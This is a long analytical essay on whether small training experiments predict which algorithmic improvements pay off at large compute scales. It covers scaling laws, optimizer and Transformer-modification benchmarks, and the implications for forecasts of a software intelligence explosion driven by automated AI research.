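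Small gains in compute efficiency are harder to detect than large ones. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a tenfold gain lowers the reducible loss by 11%, but a 1.2-fold gain lowers it by only 0.9%. Repeat runs of the same method also differ slightly because each starts from different random numbers. If that is the main source of noise, telling a 1.2-fold gain from chance takes about 140 times as many runs as telling a tenfold gain from chance. Famous advances like the Transformer are therefore the ones a researcher could most easily have found with little compute. They are a poor guide to how much compute it takes to find the many smaller gains that companies also rely on.

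### What companies spend on experiments

The published experiments look tiny compared with what companies now spend. Patel cited public estimates that companies such as OpenAI spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting the cost of serving users. Epoch AI similarly estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, though these estimates may be based on the same information.

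There is no reliable public figure for the share of a company's compute that goes to experiments, but these estimates allow a rough guess. Grok 4's training run cost an estimated $490 million. One such run would take about a tenth of a $5 billion annual research compute budget. The rest would not all go to testing new methods, since research compute can also cover generating training data and training smaller models for release. The one-tenth share is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that final training runs make up a minority of research and development compute.

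At the Grok 4 price, $5 billion buys about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 3,000 times the compute used in all the published experiments behind Barnett's 36 innovations. Companies would be unlikely to spend that much if they could find and check everything they needed with a few hours on one chip. But the spending doesn't show which part of the work needs the most compute. Much of it may go to checking that a known idea still helps at large scale, fitting it to the rest of the company's training method, or trying many versions at once to save time.

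### Failed attempts and private results

Papers mostly report what worked. Barnett acknowledges that his totals leave out failed experiments, early exploration and the earlier research each idea builds on. The totals also leave out later papers that tested the idea at larger scale.

Counting failed attempts could make the total compute large, but only if there were a great many of them. If each of the 36 innovations had 100 failed rivals that took as much compute as the success, the total would be about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train Grok 4. Reaching 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than 3,000 failures for each success. A large company might run that many experiments, though most would probably be smaller than the ones that end up in papers.

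Secrecy is harder to correct for, because Barnett could study only open models and the companies with the most compute publish little about their methods. Sutskever told Patel that he had opinions on how to make models learn more like people but could not discuss them freely. If the best recent ideas came from large private experiments, the published record would understate how much compute discoveries now take. The sample also leans towards the two developers whose models Barnett studied, because companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3. The sample also covers only pretraining, not the experiments behind reinforcement learning.

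The compute each test takes matters even more in automated search, because a program that tries thousands of designs has to test most of them on small models and will keep the ones that do well there. Those designs may do relatively worse at larger sizes. The Evolved Transformer, which came from such a search, did so in tests by Tay and colleagues. The same kind of search would discard the hypothetical method B unless it also measured how quickly each design improved as the models grew.

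## Whether small experiments predict large ones

The hypothetical method B loses to the old method in any single test at 10²⁰ FLOP, but a researcher who tests both at several sizes can see the gap narrowing. With the exponents assumed earlier, B's reducible loss is 13% higher than the old method's at 10¹⁸ FLOP and only 6% higher at 10²⁰. Identifying a method that wins only at large scale can therefore take little compute, provided that small runs reveal the trend and the trend continues.

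### Forecasting from a series of small runs

To predict which of two methods will reach a lower loss at a planned compute budget, a developer trains models of several sizes with each method, using the same data and tuning the settings for each size. The developer then fits a scaling law to each method's losses and extends both curves to the planned budget. Before committing to that budget, the developer uses the new method to train one model that is larger than the others but well short of the planned size, and checks whether its loss falls on the predicted curve.

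The weak point is the exponent. Suppose the small runs span 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and the old method's exponent is 0.100. In the middle of the range, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the new method's reducible loss is 2% higher. If the new method's exponent is $\alpha_n$, the ratio of the two reducible losses at a budget of $C$ is

$$\frac{R_n}{R_o} = 1.02\left(\frac{C}{10^{19}}\right)^{-(\alpha_n-0.100)}$$

and the new method's compute-equivalent gain is this ratio raised to the power −10 (that is, −1/0.100). The table shows what the developer would predict for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

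| Fitted exponent of the new method | Crossover point (FLOP) | Predicted gain at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1000 | None | 0.82 |
| 0.1025 | 3 × 10²² | 1.2 |
| 0.1050 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 |

If the true exponent is 0.1025, the new method is the better choice. But the developer would reject it if the estimate were 0.0025 too low, and would overestimate its gain by half if the estimate were 0.0025 too high.

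Errors of that size are easy to make. Across the tested range, an exponent difference of 0.0025 changes the ratio of the losses by about 1.2%, or 0.012 if the reducible loss is near 1. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) trained the same Transformer five times for an eighth of its full schedule and found a standard deviation of 0.005 in the loss. With that noise and one run per method at each end of the range, the measured change in the gap between two methods has a standard error of 0.010, almost as large as the 0.012 difference. More sizes and more repeats reduce this error, but they don't help if the developer tuned one method badly.

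The larger run, at 10²² FLOP, is useful even though it takes only a ten-thousandth of the planned compute. At that size, the new method would be 2.0% behind, 0.3% behind or 1.5% ahead, depending on which of the three exponents in the table is correct. A developer who finds it 0.3% behind has good reason to expect it to win at 10²⁶ FLOP, although it has not yet beaten the old method in any run.

### Predicting a loss and choosing a method

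OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. One developer of a later model, GPT-4.5, described predictable test loss as a defining feature of the whole GPT series, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes on a discussion among its developers.

Even a forecast of a method's loss that is accurate to within 1% is too coarse to tell whether a change equivalent to 20% more compute helps. By the rule of Kaplan's team, a 1% difference in loss is equivalent to about 22% more compute. In one respect, comparing two methods is easier than predicting the loss of one, because both share the same data and the same form of curve, so some of the errors cancel.

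This may explain how the GPT-4.5 team could trust its loss forecasts even though one of its members, Alex Paino, warned about ideas that look good only at small scale. His remark, quoted by Epoch AI, is useful testimony, but it comes with no count of how many ideas failed or how badly. The team also did what Lockwood's notes call "very large de-risking runs" before the main one, so even developers with good scaling laws evidently did not want to rely on small models alone.

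Small experiments can also mislead for reasons that have little to do with exponents. One speaker warned that if the test text resembles the training text, a change that only helps a model memorise will seem to make it smarter, so the team's best test was OpenAI's unpublished code. The team also faced a fault that crashed training only once every hundred or thousand steps, which a short test could easily miss.

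### Changes that failed in a common test

Narang and colleagues at Google wanted to know why developers had adopted so few of the published changes to the Transformer. They rebuilt about 50 variants in one codebase and trained them on the same text with the same settings, keeping either the parameter count or the compute roughly equal where they could. The baseline had 223 million parameters. They tested the models on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and trained separate copies to translate English into German.

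Most changes did not help. Of the 51 variants in the main results, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline, and five of those were versions of the gated linear unit. The changes that helped were mostly minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team was using.

Coding mistakes are an unlikely explanation, since the inventors of six techniques checked the team's versions and all approved. Poor settings are harder to rule out, though the team tried 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and the better one reached a loss of 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182 after the same number of steps.

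However, the study is weak evidence about scale because its baseline and most of its variants were about the same size. It shows that a gain measured with one group's code and tasks often disappears elsewhere. A company that tests every idea in its own training system avoids much of that problem at any model size.

### A retest with larger models

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated Narang's comparison at Tencent with newer modifications and two model sizes. Their baseline already included SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, which had lowered the loss in Narang's experiments and have since become standard in much larger models. Switch, a mixture-of-experts model, had the lowest loss in Narang's study, and developers have since widely adopted mixture-of-experts designs too. Small tests therefore identified several changes that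 lasted, but they can't show which of the rejected variants would have done well at scale.

Zhao and colleagues tested 19 modifications, training a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each on 23 billion tokens, and measured average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Accuracy across three repeats of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six fell behind by more than two, and seven were within two. With 19 comparisons, a few apparent wins are likely by chance. After the team corrected for this, only two improvements remained: Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which changes where the network normalises its signals.

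They then trained the baseline and 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters. Seven candidates that had beaten the baseline at the smaller size finished training, and all seven beat it again. Two of the clear failures also finished, and both were still far behind. But the order of the seven candidates changed. Softpick fell from first among them to fifth or lower, and a combination that had been near the bottom came first. The rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

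The correlation of −0.27 is weak evidence against small experiments, because with only seven methods it could easily arise by chance. Several candidates were also within a few tenths of a point of one another at 1.2 billion parameters, so the test could not rank them reliably even at that size. The agreement on which methods beat the baseline is more informative, but all seven comparisons at the larger size rely on a single baseline run. The candidates' average lead rose from about 0.5 points to 1.2, which could mean that their gains grew or that the baseline run scored low by chance.

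The larger models also used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the smaller ones, because both sizes were trained on the same amount of text. This meant the larger models were trained on about 8 tokens per parameter instead of 19, so the comparison changed both model size and tokens per parameter.

HybridNorm is a clearer warning, because it failed at 3 billion parameters in a way that no curve fitted to its successful smaller runs would have predicted. Training broke down in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Until then, the usual warning sign, the size of the training signal sent back through the network, had looked normal. Zhao and colleagues blame normalising after an operation instead of before it, which is known to let signals grow as a network gets deeper. The larger model had 28 layers, compared with 24 in the smaller one. A lower learning rate might have prevented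 the failure, since the team deliberately gave every method the same settings.

Two more modifications failed at the larger size, but both had already done badly at the smaller one, so a developer would have dropped them anyway.

### Optimizers whose lead shrinks

Inventors of new optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training, have often claimed that their optimizers train models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

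They measured how many times as much text AdamW needed as the other optimizers to reach the same loss at the same model size. This ratio is close to a compute-equivalent gain, since good implementations of the more complicated optimizers add less than 10% to the computation per step.

Much of the claimed advantage of alternative optimizers over AdamW came from weak baselines. Many earlier comparisons used a learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing that one setting let AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The fastest ones, including Muon and Soap, treat each layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting every number separately.

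Their gains also shrank with size, from as much as 1.4 times in the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At the larger size, the lower loss no longer brought better benchmark results, with AdamW averaging 67.15% and Muon 66.98%. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text.

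That forecast depends on how Muon's gain over AdamW declines with model size. The gain is roughly 1.4 at 130 million parameters and 1.1 at 1.2 billion. If the whole gain falls as a power of model size, it will be about 0.9 at 7 billion, and AdamW will win. If only the part above 1 falls as a power of model size, the gain will be about 1.03, and Muon will stay slightly ahead. Both formulas fit the two figures exactly, so the predicted winner depends on which formula is used.

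The amount of training text matters as well as model size. Wen and colleagues found that the matrix methods' gains grew as each model saw more text. Muon was the best of them at up to four times the Chinchilla amount, but two other matrix methods, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times. Comparisons made partway through a run were also misleading, because the ranking could change as the learning rate fell towards the end of training.

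Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar comparison on models of up to 720 million parameters, training about 2,900 models in some 30,000 GPU-hours. They got a different ranking, with AdEMAMix and MARS, two relatives of AdamW, ahead at the largest size. The ranking also depended on training length. In the shortest runs with small batches, six optimizers beat AdamW. In longer runs, AdEMAMix took the lead and AdamW moved up to second.

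Wen and colleagues think much of the disagreement between the studies comes from batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Semenov's most carefully tuned experiments used batches of roughly 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Small batches suit a machine with a few chips, but using many chips efficiently requires large ones. A researcher with little hardware may therefore choose the wrong optimizer for a large run, even if model size doesn't affect which optimizer is best.

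### From speed contests to a large model

Muon began in 2024 in informal contests to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Moonshot AI later used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, a very large mixture-of-experts model. Wen and colleagues note that this was unusual, since most developers still used AdamW.

Muon was modified as it was scaled up. Semenov and colleagues compared the basic version with one that applies weight decay to all parameters, in models with 124, 210 and 720 million parameters. The version with weight decay did much better at every size. Weight decay often matters more in longer runs, so short contests give little incentive to discover such a fix. Kimi K2 used a further modified version, MuonClip.

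So a contest that used little compute produced an idea that Moonshot trusted in a very large run, but the contest did not establish how large the benefit would be. Moonshot's decision conflicts with the prediction that Muon would fall behind by the time models reached 7 billion parameters, but one successful run with Muon cannot show how well AdamW would have done in its place.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

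A fair test at several sizes needs good settings at each size, and searching for them in large models takes a lot of compute. Greg Yang and colleagues reduced this search by changing how a network's starting values and learning rates depend on its width, so that the best settings stay nearly the same as the model grows. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, which did better than the published GPT-3 model of that size.

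Wen and colleagues took a more empirical route. For each optimizer, they found the best settings in 12 combinations of model size and data, then fitted a formula for how each sensitive setting changes:

$$h(N,D) = a\,N^{-p}D^{-q} + b$$

Here $h$ is the best value of a setting, such as the learning rate, $N$ is the model size, and $D$ is the amount of text. To check the formula, they did a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the lowest they found.

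They report that check only for AdamW. If the formula worked less well for Muon, poor settings could explain part of the decline in its gain at 1.2 billion parameters, because the difference between gains of 1.1 and 1.3 is small.

Settings carry over much less well from one method to another. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, a fairly similar optimizer. Researchers who give every method the same settings, as Narang's and Zhao's teams did, learn which changes work without being tuned individually, which is useful to someone who wants an easy replacement. A frontier developer has the resources to tune a promising method, so it needs to know how well each one performs when well tuned.

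Synthetic tests take even less compute. In 2024, Michael Poli and colleagues trained tiny models on artificial tasks, such as recalling an item from earlier in a sequence, and found that architectures that scored better tended to reach lower losses in larger language models. Such tests can quickly rule out a design that lacks a necessary skill, but they cover only the skills that researchers thought to include, and they can't show whether a deep network will become unstable.

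### Which gains small experiments miss

Small experiments predict large ones best when a change gives the same gain at every model size. The main difficulty then is noise, which researchers can overcome by repeating runs. For example, the gated linear unit helped in Narang's small models, and developers kept it in much larger ones.

A gain that appears only as a difference in slope defeats a single small test but not a careful series. Large differences in slope are also the easiest to measure. In the worked example, an exponent difference of 0.0025 was barely detectable, and over the seven orders of magnitude from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁶ FLOP it would multiply the gain by

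$$\left(10^{7}\right)^{0.0025/0.100} \approx 1.5$$

With a flatter curve, whose exponent is 0.05, the factor would be 2.2. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the LSTM and the Transformer differ by 0.026, ten times as much. So if scaling curves keep their shape, careful small runs would probably detect a trend that leads to a gain as large as the Transformer's. They could easily miss a twofold gain, which is still worth a lot to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run.

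Small experiments are most misleading when a method is useless below some scale. If every small run is below that scale, the results show no trend to extrapolate, and a fitted curve predicts that the method will never help. Training a model to reason at length may be an example, if Epoch AI is right that it would have been a waste of time with GPT-2.

When a method's benefit seems to appear only in large models, a different measure sometimes reveals it in small ones. If a test counts only completely correct answers, small models may all score zero even though the probability they give to the right answer is already rising with scale. Researchers can also apply a new method to an existing large model. For reasoning training, this may take little compute compared with the original training run.

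Neither remedy helps much with a change to pretraining that has no measurable benefit until models are very large. Researchers would have to pretrain a model that large without results from smaller ones to justify the cost.

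## What the evidence implies for forecasts of rapid algorithmic progress

Forecasts of very fast algorithmic progress usually treat better algorithms as a single multiplier on compute. This works if improvements are scale-invariant. But if many are scale-dependent, part of the past progress that forecasters extrapolate came from larger training runs, and that part would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing.

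### One multiplier on compute

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation built at Epoch AI, is a typical example. It defines software efficiency, $S$, as the number of effective FLOP that one actual FLOP is worth, so effective compute is actual compute times $S$. Research raises $S$ according to

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\,S^{-\beta}\,I^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, $I$ is spending on software research, and $\theta$ and $\lambda$ describe how productive that spending is. If $\beta$ is positive, improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

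The model applies the same $S$ to a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and to one of 10²⁶, and the paper lists this among its limitations. If $S$ depends on training compute, $C$, as well as on the date, its growth has two parts:

$$\frac{d\ln S}{dt} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \ln S}{\partial t}}_{\text{new methods}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \ln S}{\partial \ln C}\cdot\frac{d\ln C}{dt}}_{\text{larger runs}}$$

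The new-methods term is progress when the size of training runs is fixed. The larger-runs term is the extra benefit that existing methods give as runs grow. Most historical estimates report only the total, so a forecaster who assumes fixed hardware but still uses the total is wrongly including gains that depend on larger runs.

Counting efficiency gains that come from larger training runs can greatly inflate a forecast of progress on fixed hardware. Suppose software efficiency has grown threefold a year while training compute grew 4.1-fold. Based on the small-model fits for the Transformer and the LSTM, larger runs account for a factor of 1.73 a year, and new methods account for the other 1.73. Over five years with fixed hardware, the threefold rate would predict about a 240-fold gain, but new methods alone would give about a 16-fold gain.

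Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms reach a similar split with a different calculation. Using an early version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues, they compare a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 with the 155-fold gain that would have resulted if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed compute, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Even this slower rate comes almost entirely from one invention, the Transformer. Both calculations depend on the same experiments with very small models, so their agreement does not independently confirm that the true share is about half.

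### How automated research could accelerate

A software intelligence explosion would require improvements in AI research to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so that the same chips can run two such systems.

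If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, and four systems need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Taken literally, the model then predicts infinite progress after eight months, but physical limits would eventually slow it down.

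Eth and Davidson summarise the race with a number, $r$, the returns to software research. It gives how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling takes

$$2^{\,1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1. In the notation of the formula above, $r = \lambda/\beta$.

Researchers estimate $r$ by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite a median of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their best guess for AI software as a whole is 1 to 4, which allows for gains that efficiency measurements leave out, such as new capabilities. They lower this range to 0.5 to 2 if hardware is fixed.

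The growth of software efficiency is in the numerator of $r$, so any part of that growth that came from larger runs inflates $r$. If half did, an $r$ of 1.4 would fall to 0.7, and each doubling of efficiency would take 35% more time than the last, rather than 18% less.

Progress that eventually fizzles could still be fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month and $r$ were 0.7, five doublings, a 32-fold gain, would take about 300 days.

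### The training-compute bottleneck

A developer with a fixed stock of chips can increase the compute for its largest run only up to a point, by training for longer or using a larger share of the chips. After that, gains from older inventions stop growing. The Transformer would keep its lead over the LSTM, but that lead would stop widening, so it would not make the next model better than the last.

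Epoch AI's newsletter argues that forecasters have overlooked this bottleneck. The models of the feedback loop that its author knows of include research effort, and some add experiment compute, but none treats the growth of training runs as a source of software progress. He thinks these models overstate the returns to research, and he now considers an explosion less likely than he did. Josephson's claim that compute-dependent advances produced nearly all past efficiency gains supports the same conclusion.

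Davidson, who has defended the plausibility of an intelligence explosion, accepts much of this. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he writes that if algorithmic progress were half as fast at constant training compute, $r$ would halve, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

Halving the range of 0.5 to 2 would give 0.25 to 1, which leaves no room for acceleration. But the halving may count one effect twice, because before Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate for fixed hardware, they mentioned that researchers may have been picking the easiest ideas at each new scale of compute.

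Estimates of $r$ may also need correcting upward. The newsletter's latest guess is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold, which it suggests would raise estimates of $r$ several-fold. On a logarithmic scale, tenfold growth is about 2.1 times as fast as threefold growth, so $r$ would roughly double if nothing else changed. Removing a factor of 1.73 for larger runs would leave growth of 5.8-fold a year, and $r$ would still be 1.6 times the value implied by threefold growth. The net effect of the two corrections therefore depends on whether the higher rate is right, and the evidence for it is weak.

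Fixed hardware also ends the direct benefit of larger runs. In the example with threefold annual software progress, actual training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so effective compute grows about 12-fold. With frozen hardware, only the 1.73-fold annual gain from new methods would remain. Automated researchers would have to find improvements about 4.6 times as fast as humans do to restore the old pace.

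### Progress through better data

Training compute may be less of a bottleneck if most recent progress came from better data. The newsletter's author raises the possibility that AI systems could drive an intelligence explosion just by building better reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatically checked answers. He doesn't know how far this could go, and improvements in data may also depend on scale.

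Forethought's 2026 essay examines why data might become harder to improve. Developers now improve their data partly by drawing on existing human knowledge. They filter out poor text, pay experts to demonstrate tasks, and ask models to reproduce human-written software. Once AI systems are better than the best humans at AI research, they will have to create better examples than any that exist, which takes thinking time and therefore compute.

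AI systems may also be worse at using techniques they invent than at using established ones. Today's models were trained on millions of tutorials and programs built around the Transformer. A new technique would have no such literature, and current models need many examples to learn something well.

Davidson expects these problems to slow an explosion but not stop it, and he would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. His argument assumes that the extra difficulty is about the same at every stage, so every step takes longer but each can still be faster than the last. He offers no measurement to support this assumption. If better data became harder to create with each generation of models, $r$ itself would fall.

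### The experiment-compute bottleneck

Even if training runs do not need to grow, researchers need compute to test their ideas. Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $K$ is experiment compute, $L$ is cognitive labour and $Y$ is the pace of software progress, each measured relative to today. The weight $\alpha$ sets the importance of compute. The substitution parameter $\rho$ sets how well one input can replace the other. If $\rho$ is negative, a shortage of compute caps progress, however many researchers there are.

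To find the ceiling, hold $K$ at 1 and let $L$ grow without limit. With a negative $\rho$, the term $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero, so

$$Y_{\max} = \alpha^{1/\rho}$$

With equal weights and $\rho = -0.2$, this is $0.5^{-5} = 32$. Even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could make software progress at most 32 times as fast as today. Davidson works through this case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table gives results for other values of $\rho$, also with equal weights.

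| Increase in cognitive labour | $\rho=-0.4$ | $\rho=-0.2$ | $\rho=-0.1$ | $\rho=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No ceiling |

Davidson reports that economic estimates of $\rho$ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. He was responding to an Epoch AI post that used an estimate of −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that an explosion would soon slow down.

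He thinks $\rho$ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. A maximum speed-up below 10 seems implausible to him, because abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the system. Manufacturing offers few such opportunities. Studies of other industries also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if all researchers were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

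Davidson also objects that economists usually estimate $\rho$ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. An explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude, so extrapolation is very risky. This is a good reason to distrust −0.4, but it doesn't support a value between −0.2 and 0. For that range, he relies on judgement and conversations with researchers.

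He concludes that compute would probably not hold back the early stages, because values of $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results at first. The table supports this for a tenfold increase in labour, but by a thousandfold increase progress is already three times as fast with $\rho = 0$ as with $\rho = -0.2$.

The assumption of equal weights matters more than Davidson suggests. With $\rho = -0.2$, the ceiling is 243 if the weight on compute is one third, but only 7.6 if it is two thirds. If companies spend efficiently, this weight should equal compute's share of research spending at today's mix of inputs. A company that spends twice as much on experiment compute as on researchers would therefore face a much lower ceiling than in the standard example.

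### What AI companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution at AI companies directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company will buy more compute per researcher, and the size of that response shows how easily one can replace the other. Their estimating equation is

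$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ the number of employees, $w$ the wage and $p$ the price of compute. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, equals $1/(1-\rho)$. A value above 1 means that labour can replace compute without hitting a ceiling.

The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that is right, compute is not a serious bottleneck, because researchers can make up for a shortage of it.

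They then assumed that what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments:

$$E = x\,\frac{K}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

where $K_{\text{train}}$ is training compute and $x$ measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier is good enough, $x$ is 1,000. This changed the estimate of $\sigma$ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace these experiments at all.

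The two answers differ because the price of a unit of compute and the price of a near-frontier experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and companies shifted their spending towards it, which suggests that compute and labour are substitutes. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew so quickly. If companies were buying experiments, they spent a growing share of their budgets on the input that was getting more expensive, as they would if labour could not easily replace it.

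Allowing for errors in the underlying data raises the standard error of the second estimate to 0.42. If $\sigma$ were two standard errors above the estimate, it would be about 0.74, and the maximum speed-up with equal weights would be about sevenfold.

Extrapolation from small tests can sustain an acceleration only if AI systems keep getting better at it, so that the tests they need keep shrinking relative to the frontier. Whitfill and Wu find that a fixed $x$ changes neither the estimate of $\sigma$ nor the conditions for an explosion, because it multiplies the number of useful experiments both before and after automation.

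The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, as they acknowledge. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the near-perfect fit they report is unsurprising.

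The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar in every robustness test. But when the price of compute is calculated differently, the first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89. The new estimate is statistically indistinguishable from the threshold of 1 and, taken at face value, would fall below it.

$\sigma$ matters so much because it changes the condition for explosive growth. Let $\gamma$ be the weight on compute when $\sigma = 1$.

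| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | $r > 1$ |
| Exactly 1 | $(1-\gamma)\,r > 1$ |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves ($\beta < 0$) |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible because it would let human researchers alone produce an explosion. The middle condition, with equal weights, halves $r$. Halving Eth and Davidson's guess of 1 to 4 gives 0.5 to 2, the range they use for fixed hardware.

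### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such, and that better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. If every doubling of software efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments the hardware can support, labour and experiments grow together and neither becomes a bottleneck. The condition for an explosion is then $r > 1$ again, even if $\sigma$ is below 1.

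A sceptic can argue that only experiments close to the frontier are informative. Better algorithms increase the effective size of experiments and of the largest training run by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests and that algorithmic progress has not slowed. Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks explains why we would expect a slowdown if near-frontier experiments were essential. The largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can now run fewer such experiments.

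Because some algorithmic gains depend on scale, the steady pace of past progress is weaker evidence that rapid progress will continue. Measured progress could have stayed steady because larger training runs got more out of the Transformer, even while the discovery of new methods slowed.

Gains that grow with scale also weaken the claim that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments. The hypothetical method B has a gain of 4 at 10²⁶ FLOP, 1 at 10²² and 0.5 at 10²⁰. A company that adopts it gets a much better frontier model, but its tests at 10²² FLOP would need as much compute as before, and those at 10²⁰ would need twice as much for the same result.

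Even so, small experiments have clearly improved. In the 2026 comparison of datasets and training recipes, the improvement between 2019 and 2025 in models trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP was equivalent to a roughly 15-fold increase in compute. A company could also hold its largest model's capability steady for a while and use efficiency gains to run more experiments at that level. The experiment bottleneck would then ease over time, though probably more slowly than the growth of effective compute at the frontier suggests.

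Eth and Davidson discuss a related obstacle, the months it takes to train a frontier model. A developer could use a 30-fold efficiency gain to cut the next run to a third of the length and still have ten times the effective compute. If the developer relied on method B, a run a third of the size would lose only about 15% of B's gain. Scale dependence is therefore not a strong reason to think training runs cannot get shorter.

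### Why scale dependence can argue either way

Forethought's notes draw two opposite conclusions from the importance of scale-dependent methods. If less of past progress would have happened at constant compute, we should expect less progress from automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips. But past progress is also a poorer guide to the future, because each new scale of compute may make different inventions useful.

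Reinforcement learning with automatic checks may be an example of such an invention. A model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reinforce its successes, so a model that always fails learns little. Large numbers of automated researchers limited to the compute of 2018 might have missed the method or found no use for it. According to the notes, an explosion that began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might similarly yield many algorithms that were unavailable at 10²⁷.

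The case for slower progress is better supported because it rests on measured differences between methods, although the models were small. The possibility of undiscovered inventions at larger scales mainly widens the range of outcomes. New scales might offer fewer useful inventions than old ones, and the freeze on hardware would keep researchers from reaching even larger scales. That possibility matters most for timing, since a later explosion would start with more compute and perhaps a fresher set of ideas to try.

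### A new paradigm that needs less compute

Both bottlenecks would matter much less if AI systems found an approach that learned with far less data and compute. Eth and Davidson suggest that a hardware shortage could push automated researchers away from machine learning and its compute-heavy training runs. The replacement might rely more on reasoning and explicit design, perhaps with no training.

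Forecasters who expect rapid algorithmic progress think there is room for improvement mainly because of the human brain. They expect the first AI systems able to automate AI research to use orders of magnitude more training compute than a brain uses while a person grows up. Humans also learn new skills from far fewer examples than current models need.

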